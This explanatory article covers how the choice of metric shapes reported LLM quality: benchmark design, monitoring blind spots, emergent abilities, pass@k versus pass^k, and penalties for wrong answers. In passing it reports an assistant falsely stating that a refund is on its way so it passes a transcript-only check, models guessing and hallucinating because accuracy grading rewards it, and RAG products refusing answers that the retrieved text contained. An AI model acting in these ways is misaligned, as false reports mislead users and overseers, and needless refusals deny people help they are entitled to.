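# How the choice of metric changes the apparent quality of language models, and what to monitor in deployed applications

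## How model quality is measured and what infrastructure monitoring records

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to respond to text with text. Businesses usually build such a model into an LLM application, a product that combines the model with prompts, retrieved documents, tools and surrounding code. To measure the quality of either one, someone has to choose tasks, collect outputs, score them and combine the scores. A different choice at any of these steps can produce a different number for the same system.

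Engineers also use infrastructure monitoring to track whether an online service responds, how fast it responds, how often it returns errors and how much of its capacity is in use. The practice is older than language models and large services can't do without it, but it shows little about whether a model's answers are right.

### The measurement chain

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing language models, and found that they share the same structure. The designers start from a phenomenon, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning, and pick a task to represent it, such as grade-school word problems. They then score the answers by some rule and make a claim about the phenomenon. A company that tests its own product follows the same steps.

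An invented online shop has a support assistant that answers questions about refunds. The shop accepts returns of full-price goods within 30 days of delivery and of sale goods within 14. A customer writes that the headphones she bought in the sale arrived 20 days ago, and asks whether she can send them back. The assistant replies, "Sorry, no. Sale items have to come back within 14 days." The reply is correct, but how it affects the shop's reported quality depends on the metric.

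Suppose the shop's team tests the assistant on 180 questions about full-price goods and 20 about sale goods, and it gets 171 of the full-price questions and 8 of the sale questions right. It scores 179 out of 200, or 89.5%. With 100 questions of each kind and the same success rates (95% and 40%), it would score 67.5%. The first mix could be defensible for an ordinary week and the second for the week after a sale. A mix that nobody chose is harder to defend, and it is common. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% took some of them from such datasets. One of their examples is an exam taken without calculators. The examiners picked numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it does not predict the model's accuracy with larger numbers.

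The assistant then produces its output under conditions that the tester sets. In live use, the application searches the shop's policy pages and adds what it finds to the prompt. A tester who pastes in the correct page by hand raises the score by removing every search failure. Some variation remains even when the tester holds everything fixed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and similar bodies, warns that outputs vary even with the randomness setting at zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. It adds that two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

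The scoring rule comes next. It turns one output into a number or a pass/fail verdict. If the team's rule requires the phrase "not eligible", the headphones answer fails, even though it told the customer what she needed to know. A person who compares the meaning of the reply with the policy would pass it. Rigid rules are the norm in published work. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching, and 40.7% used it as the only rule.

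In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), the ranking of four open models shifted a great deal with the wording of the prompt when the scoring relied on rigid methods such as pattern matching. The rank correlation across wordings was 0.31, where 1 would mean the same order every time. It was 0.92 when a language model judged the meaning of the answers, so much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's own models, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results, with a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to the grading and the tasks, but the model also got a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which it acts), so it is unknown how much of the 53-point gain came from the scoring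 rule.

A scoring rule can also check the wrong thing. If it checks only the conversation, an assistant will pass by writing that a refund is on its way, even if no refund exists. Querying the payment system would show whether the refund exists. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome.

A metric is a scoring rule together with a way of combining its results over many cases. If the assistant answers the headphones question correctly on 75% of attempts, the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, a figure Anthropic gives in its own example. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The team could therefore report 42%, 75% or 98% for the same answers. The highest figure suits a programmer who can discard failed attempts and keep one that works. For products whose customers ask once and act on the reply, Anthropic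 favours the strictest measure, the chance that all three attempts succeed.

Combining results across different questions can also hide poor performance on a slice, which is a subset of traffic that shares a property, such as one language, one server type or, here, one kind of purchase. The assistant scores 89.5% overall but is wrong more often than right on sale goods.

Last, the team needs a baseline to interpret the assistant's 89.5% score. If the previous version got 173 of 200 right (86.5%), the new one looks three points better. If the shop's human staff get 94%, it looks four and a half points worse. The three-point improvement may also be due to chance. If the two test runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.895 × 0.105/200 + 0.865 × 0.135/200), or about 3.2 points, which is larger than the improvement. In the review by Bean and colleagues,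 only 16.0% of the benchmarks had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and only 32.4% had a human baseline.

Every number in this chain is to some degree a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters. The shop wants customers to receive the decision its policy prescribes. A test score measures this indirectly, and a thumbs-up from the customer measures it rather badly, since a customer who is wrongly told she will get a refund has good reason to click it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sees a related danger in automation, which can lead evaluators to focus on whatever a machine can easily score.

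### Tests, live traffic and LLM judges

Offline evaluation runs a fixed set of test cases outside live use. A team can repeat it before every release without exposing customers to mistakes. However, customers may ask things the set does not contain, so a high score can give false confidence.

In live measurement, the team scores a sample of real conversations or records what customers did next. This finds problems that no test author thought of, but only after customers have encountered them, and there is usually no reference answer to score against.

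An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs, usually against written criteria. It can accept correct refund answers in many phrasings that a pattern match would reject, and it costs far less than human reviewers. But its verdicts can change between runs, and Anthropic and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advise checking them against human judgements.

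There is little evidence yet on which forms of live measurement work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that proposed an approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation of it, 24 evaluated it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live production.

### What infrastructure monitoring records

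Infrastructure monitoring usually starts with the four "golden signals" listed in *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping large services running. Latency is the time a service takes to answer a request. Traffic is the demand on the service, e.g. requests per second. Errors are the share of requests that fail. Engineers mostly count failures using the numeric status code that a web server attaches to each response, where 200 means success and 500 means a failure inside the server. Saturation is how full the service is, measured on whichever resource is scarcest, such as memory.

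Average latency can also mislead. Google points out that a service with a mean latency of 100 milliseconds can easily have 1% of its requests take five seconds. Engineers therefore track the slowest requests separately, as the refund team should do with sale goods.

The data behind these signals come in three types: metrics, logs and traces. The *Observability primer* in the documentation for OpenTelemetry, a widely used toolkit for recording such data, gives standard definitions. Operations engineers use "metric" more loosely than the sense above, for any number aggregated over a period of time, such as an error rate or processor use. A log is a message with a timestamp, not necessarily tied to any one request. A trace is the linked record of every step taken to answer one request. In the shop's case, the steps are the arrival of the question, the search of the policy pages, the call to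 the model and the reply. Deciding what to record for each step is harder for LLM applications than for ordinary web services.

Monitoring and observability overlap in practice, and vendors often use the words interchangeably. Monitoring means checking for problems that somebody has anticipated. For example, the shop's engineers know that the refund tool can fail, so they set an alert for when more than 2% of calls to it return an error. Observability is the ability to work out from recorded data why a system behaved as it did, even when nobody foresaw the behavior. Suppose customers complain about contradictory advice on sale goods, a problem for which no alert exists. If the traces include the policy text that the search returned, an engineer can read a few of the bad conversations and discover that the search has been fetching last year's page since Tuesday. She would have to guess at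 the cause if the traces included only timings and status codes.

### A wrong answer with a success code

Suppose another customer asks about sale headphones that arrived 20 days ago. This time the assistant replies, "Yes, you have 30 days from delivery." The server returns the response after 1.1 seconds with code 200. The monitoring system records one more request, its latency, no error and negligible load. A correct reply of the same length and speed would have produced the same entries.

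Latency, traffic, status-code errors and saturation depend only on a response's status code, its timing and the load it places on the servers. A fault that changes only the response's text leaves all four signals unchanged, so no alert threshold on them can distinguish a wrong answer from a right one.

Many faults do not meet that condition, because wrong content often has side effects. A rambling answer takes longer to generate, a malformed instruction to another program may crash it, and customers who get a useless reply may ask again and increase traffic. Some side effects may even make a metric look better. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) includes fallback to weaker models and aggressive caching among the cost-saving measures that reduce correctness without triggering alerts. Using a smaller model or a stored reply usually shortens response time, so the latency graph would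 probably improve.

The people who designed the signals already knew this. Google's definition of an error explicitly includes an HTTP 200 response with the wrong content. Its engineers add that counting failure codes will miss these cases and that only end-to-end tests, which send a request through the whole system and examine the response, will catch them.

*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes one fault that infrastructure monitoring would catch and one that it missed. Both come from stress tests of the authors' own gateway, software that passes requests from an application to several model providers. In the first, a provider briefly returned errors and 100 test agents all retried at the same fixed interval. The retries used up the provider's rate limit each time, and 25% of requests failed permanently. Any error-rate alert would catch this. In the second, two processes handling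 the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the later write erased the other's turn. The model went on answering from an incomplete conversation, but every request returned HTTP status 200 (success), and latency, error rate and server health did not change. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they were also scoring how consistently the model kept to its assigned persona, and that score fell when many sessions ran at once. They work for a gateway vendor and the faults arose under artificial load, so we can't tell from this case how often this happens to customers, but the mechanism is clear and they reproduced it.

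A real case like the refund answer reached a tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow, and the tribunal held the airline liable. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, attributes the failure to the lack of any component that checked the chatbot's statements against the policy. Bajaj classes 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent in this way. The incidents come from court papers, regulatory filings and published post-mortems, which can't include failures that nobody noticed, so the percentage is a weak guide to how common silent failures are.

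Bajaj draws a more useful distinction between two reasons why a failure goes undetected, meaning that none of the measures in place leaves its normal range. The reason is structural if no measure built from the available data could have revealed the failure, and incidental if a suitable measure was possible but nobody had deployed it. The headphones answer went undetected for an incidental reason, since the shop already holds the delivery date and the sale price, and checking the assistant's promise against them would have caught the mistake.

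## Emergent abilities that appear or vanish with the metric

As developers add parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and training text, a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text falls along a smooth, predictable curve. Its scores on particular tasks don't always improve as smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

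The examples come from models of 2020 to 2022. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did clearly better. Even the largest GPT-3 failed Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed at 540 billion parameters without the design changes they had suggested.

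If abilities appear suddenly as models grow, tests on a small model can't show what a larger one will be able to do, including things its developers don't want it to do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way the models were scored. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

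### How an exact match turns steady progress into a jump

A model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Suppose it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all L tokens in an answer are right is then p^L. Exact match scores an answer 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise, so the average score over many questions is about p^L.

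| Chance that each token is right (p) | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 30 tokens | Average wrong tokens in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.3 |

The last column is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises, so counting wrong tokens would show steady progress. The 30-token exact-match score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.81 adds about 0.06 percentage points to the score, while raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about 19.

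Schaeffer and colleagues connect this with model size through the training loss, a measure of prediction error that falls smoothly as models grow. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of p, the probability that the model gave to the correct token. So p is e^(−loss), and the exact-match score for an answer of L tokens is e^(−L × loss). In an invented family of models, the loss is 0.2 at one billion parameters and halves with each tenfold increase in size. The 30-token scores at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters are then 0.2%, 5%, 22% and 47%. On a chart of the first two or three sizes, the ability would seem to appear suddenly, although the loss halved at every step.

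One detail in the list by Wei and colleagues fits this account. GPT-3 managed three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters but four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion, and longer answers do need a higher p. (Longer sums are also harder in other ways, so the pattern doesn't settle anything.)

Token errors are not independent in practice, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, so p^L explains the shape of the curve but predicts particular scores poorly. A model that forgets to carry a one may get two digits wrong, and some questions are harder than others throughout. Both effects concentrate the errors in fewer answers, so more answers are entirely right than p^L predicts. In the extreme case, a model gets 80% of its answers completely right and every token of the others wrong, and then p and the exact-match score are both 0.80 at any length. Without independence, p guarantees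 only that the exact-match score lies between 1 − L(1 − p) and p. For ten tokens and p = 0.95, that range is 0.50 to 0.95, compared with a score of 0.60 under independence.

Small test sets make low scores even harder to distinguish from zero. With 200 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 0.5%. A model whose true exact-match rate is 0.12% (p = 0.80, 30 tokens) would get all 200 wrong about 78% of the time, scoring the same as a model that cannot do the task at all. It would take roughly 2,400 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

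Multiple-choice answers are a single token, so p^L can't produce a jump there. The usual score can still jump on a single question, because it is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. If the top wrong option stays at 0.35, raising the correct option from 0.20 to 0.34 leaves the score at 0, and a further 0.02 raises it to 1. The Brier score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. It sums the squared differences between those probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. Even with the usual score, the average over questions jumps only if many of them switch from 0 to 1 at about the same model size; otherwise it rises gradually.

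Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and large test sets for anyone who prefers thresholds. Product teams often have good reason to prefer thresholds. For example, a bank account number with one wrong digit is useless, and giving it partial credit would overstate the system's quality. Exact matching on long outputs also magnifies regressions. If the probability of getting each token right falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the exact-match score for a 30-token output drops from 74% to 40%, while the average number of wrong tokens rises only from 0.3 to 0.9. A team that records both numbers can see that a small change in the model has caused a large loss for customers.

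### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact matching, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped abruptly with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the correct answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions so that they could measure low accuracies, and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact matching. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.

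This is the most convincing of the paper's tests because only the scoring changed. However, the curve includes only four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic because it ignores the size of the error. The sum of 1,234 and 5,678 is 6,912, and the answers 6,913 and 9,912 are each one digit off, but the first misses by 1 and the second by 3,000.

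Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the published examples of emergence. Most of the models were private, so they worked from published scores. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they calculated an emergence score by dividing the gap between the family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. The score is high when a single increase in size accounts for most of the gain. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a list that one of the original proponents had annotated by hand, emergence appeared under only 4 metrics, and two of those, exact string match and the multiple-choice rule, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps, the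 jumps disappeared.

The 92% depends partly on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, so it isn't enough by itself to establish that they caused the jumps. Chance could also have produced some of the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They estimate around a million combinations, but those figures multiply to 88,000, which is still enough for some striking jumps to occur by chance.

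Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced sudden jumps in measured ability in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on small photographs. The squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they scored the same networks by the share of test images whose error fell below a cutoff, the ability to rebuild images appeared suddenly for some cutoffs. They got similar curves for networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a group of up to five was classified correctly.

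The image experiments prove that a metric alone can create a jump, but they can't show that metrics created the jumps in language models. The paper's limitations section allows that language models may have emergent abilities and says only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was less guarded in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

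### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection in their 2022 paper, which warns that exact matching on long answers may make gradual gains look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They still thought the metric was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to match.

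In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted results on 12 datasets against training loss instead of model size. Models with equal loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school maths problems in both languages), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

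Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss passed the same threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but they show that it can improve without the model getting better at picking the right option. Suppose a four-option test has its correct answers spread evenly across the options. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 and one that puts 0.25 on every option scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything that links questions to answers. Only a score below 0.75 reflects any ability to pick the right option, and the models reached that only after the loss passed the threshold.

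This weakens the LaMDA result. Du and colleagues infer from the size of the published values that Schaeffer and colleagues divided their Brier scores by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on those four tasks, and the smooth curve contained a threshold. The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. Even if it is wrong, a continuous metric that rewards something other than the ability in question can make improvement look smooth, just as exact match can make it look abrupt.

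The evidence from Du and colleagues also has gaps. They tried continuous metrics only on the two exams, so they showed the jump in maths only with exact matching. The value 2.2 holds only for their training text and tokenizer.

Training is expensive, so researchers usually train one model of each size and can't tell the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which set arbitrary choices such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a cluster that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. For some seeds, performance jumped as size increased, while for others it rose steadily. The average over all seeds changed more gradually, since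 it depended on the share of runs that succeeded.

To check that exact matching hadn't created the clusters, they rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is continuous. The clusters remained. They then made 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open family of language models, reset part of each at random, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, they split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25% or above, where 25% is the level of guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001).

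A score near zero on a four-option exam is worse than guessing. Those copies had not learned to answer in the required format, and Zhao and colleagues, following earlier work, think learning the format is the main source of sudden gains on MMLU. That is a much smaller change than suddenly learning 57 subjects. Their experiments used toy models and partly reset ones, because hundreds of full training runs of a large model would be too expensive, so it is uncertain how much luck matters at the largest sizes.

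As of late 2026, researchers have not settled on either of the original positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all. Researchers have since seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during single training runs. The survey leaves open which changes in performance reflect a real change of mechanism. Some of the disagreement is about the definition of emergence. Wei and colleagues define it by the absence of an ability in smaller models, and Schaeffer and colleagues by a sharp and unpredictable change. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) thinks that arguments over metrics and loss thresholds miss the nature of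 emergence altogether.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on specific tasks remains hard to extrapolate even with carefully constructed metrics. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple curve when researchers control the training conditions, but without that control, emergence, noisy metrics and differences in how developers build their models frequently break the pattern.

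### Success in any run and success in every run

The same algebra applies to agents, which are systems where a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. If each of k independent runs succeeds with probability s, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^k, and the probability that all of them succeed is s^k. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or 8%. Researchers call the first figure pass@k and the second pass^k, which are easy to confuse in print.

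Independence fails here too, mainly because tasks differ. An agent with a 60% average might succeed 60% of the time on every task, or always solve 60% of the tasks and never solve the rest. In the second case, pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those the agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. Retrying can help only with tasks the agent solves on some runs.

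*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) illustrates how far real agents are from the simple formula by testing them on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs of each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of single runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, the chance of 20 successes in a row would have been about 0.002%. Its actual pass^20 was 46.89%, so most of its successes came from tasks that it solves almost every time. Kimi-K3 was much less consistent. It solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was 17.60%.

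The ranking changes with the metric. Kimi-K3 leads on pass@20 (success in at least one of 20 runs), while Claude Opus 5 leads on pass^20 (success in all 20) with 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra is fifth on single runs but second on pass^20. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three runs instead of at least one.

A team that has made ten runs of a task can still estimate these figures for three. If an agent succeeded in six of the ten, there are 120 ways to choose three runs, of which four contain only failures and 20 contain only successes. The estimated chance is therefore 116/120 (97%) that at least one of three runs succeeds and 20/120 (17%) that all three do. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the general formula for pass@k. If C of N runs succeeded, the estimate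 is 1 − A/B, where A is the number of ways to choose k of the N − C failures and B is the number of ways to choose k of all N runs. This estimate is correct on average, unlike 1 − (1 − C/N)^k. The team should calculate each figure separately for each task and then average over tasks, because starting from the overall success rate would treat all tasks as equally hard.

According to the framework, zero successes also don't establish that the true probability of success is zero. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks in one category. Even if those 54 attempts were independent and equally hard, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5% at 95% confidence.

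Many agent tests grade each run on a scale and then count it as a pass if it scores above some cutoff. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets the cutoff at 0.75, ranks models by their success in all three runs, and checks how the ranking changes at other cutoffs. Between 0.70 and 0.80 the order hardly changes, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89. At 0.90 the correlation falls to 0.74, which means about 13% of model pairs swap places, ignoring ties.

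The right figure for an application depends on who checks the results and how often the same task recurs. Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k runs succeeds, is the relevant figure when a quick, reliable check, such as a programmer's test suite, can pick out the good attempt. It is also the relevant figure for judging whether a model could help someone do harm, since an attacker can keep trying. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well an agent will do after training. More training may still be worth trying when pass@k is far above pass@1, a gap that developers sometimes read as a sign that training could turn occasional successes into regular ones.

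When many people each ask once, the single-run rate is the share who get what they need. If the online shop's assistant is right on 75% of attempts, about 750 of 1,000 customers get a correct answer, regardless of how the successes are spread across questions. The all-of-three measure that Anthropic favours for such products adds information about consistency, such as whether two customers with the same question are likely to get the same decision.

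Success in every run matters when a job repeats and nobody checks each result. An agent that reconciles a company's payments correctly on 99% of nights has only a 74% chance of completing a 30-night month without a mistake, if the nights are independent. For a 95% chance, it would need to succeed on 99.8% of nights. The success rates of the steps within a run multiply in the same way, unless the agent can notice and repair a failed step. If each of 20 steps works 95% of the time, only 36% of runs succeed completely.

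## Two models whose order reverses when wrong answers are penalised

Pass/fail scoring usually treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A customer can ask someone else after hearing "I don't know" but may act on a wrong answer. In September 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of two models in which the ranking depends on whether wrong answers are penalised more than "I don't know".

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible and gives as few wrong answers as possible, but developers often report only the share of correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about a research paper of the same name, gives the share of responses in each category for o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini.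 The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, among questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and a declined one earns 0. Then o4-mini scores 0.24 − 0.75k on average, and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 0.22 − 0.26k. The scores are equal when 0.02 = 0.49k, so k is about 0.04. Above that penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. Because OpenAI rounded its percentages, the true crossing point could be from 0.02 to 0.06. With k = 1, o4-mini scores −0.51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −0.04, so a program that declined every question would beat both models.

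In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reran the comparison. The newer model got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so their scores cross at a penalty of about 0.08 per wrong answer. The researchers then told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess. The newer model declined only 1.5% of the questions, down from 63.2%, and overtook o4-mini on accuracy, with 21.8% against 20.2%. So o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often. The newer model's extra answers were right only about 9% of the time (accuracy rose by 5.8 points while declined answers fell by 61.7), so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

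### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In the research paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that tests like this help to keep hallucinations (plausible but false statements) common. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, right-or-wrong grading gives it p points on average, while "I don't know" gets 0. Answering therefore scores higher on average even when p is tiny. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

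Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined graded answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its criteria could give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer containing factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they may unintentionally select for guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes how training on a benchmark can encourage guessing more directly. When developers train a model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a response earns no reward unless it contains a number that matches the reference answer.

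In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how this incentive affects whether a simple safeguard looks worthwhile. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice, and declined to answer if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When each error lost a point, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, and the other three models' scores rose too.

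The experiment shows that accuracy gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess, but not how often they have acted on it. OpenAI did release gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy.

### A penalty that follows from a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, since a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary accuracy, 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

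For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, while the 2026 paper has 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% it should decline, because its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

In an invented test of 100 questions, the model has a 90% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, a 60% chance for each of another 30 and a 10% chance for each of the last 30.

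| Which questions it answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Points at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 57 | 43 | 0 | 57% | −72 |
| Those at 60% or above | 54 | 16 | 30 | 54% | 6 |
| Only those at 90% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 36% | 24 |

Accuracy puts these policies in the opposite order to the penalised score.

To follow the best policy, a model has to estimate accurately how likely it is to answer correctly. The four leading models in the 2026 experiment did this poorly. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have done better by declining every question.

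Stating the threshold also makes the comparison fairer. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking depends partly on how cautious each developer happened to make its model. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could follow stated thresholds well and still guess too much in ordinary use.

### When declining is the failure

Scoring "I don't know" as zero is appropriate only if declining to answer does no harm, which is seldom true in a product. If a declined answer loses d points, the wrong-answer penalty at which OpenAI's two models score equally rises from 0.04 to (0.02 + 0.51d)/0.49, or about 0.56 when d = 0.5. Whether gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better choice therefore depends on what happens to users when it declines to answer, which it does on 52% of questions.

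Some commercial systems are also too cautious. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) products, which search a set of documents before answering, as the shop's assistant does. In pilot runs, a third of one product's failures were refusals to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer. An accuracy score would count these refusals as errors and a penalised score would give them zero, but neither would show that the search had found the answer.

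Another objection is that no single penalty suits every use. For example, Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They also accept that sorting responses into right, wrong and declined is crude. It doesn't account for the size of an error or for hedged answers such as "probably 1987, but check".

### Factual tests that adopted penalties

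*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of 1. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate models at launch, with 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36%, had the highest penalised score, 4.8. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get fully right, giving it a score of about −10. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have come fourth, because only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

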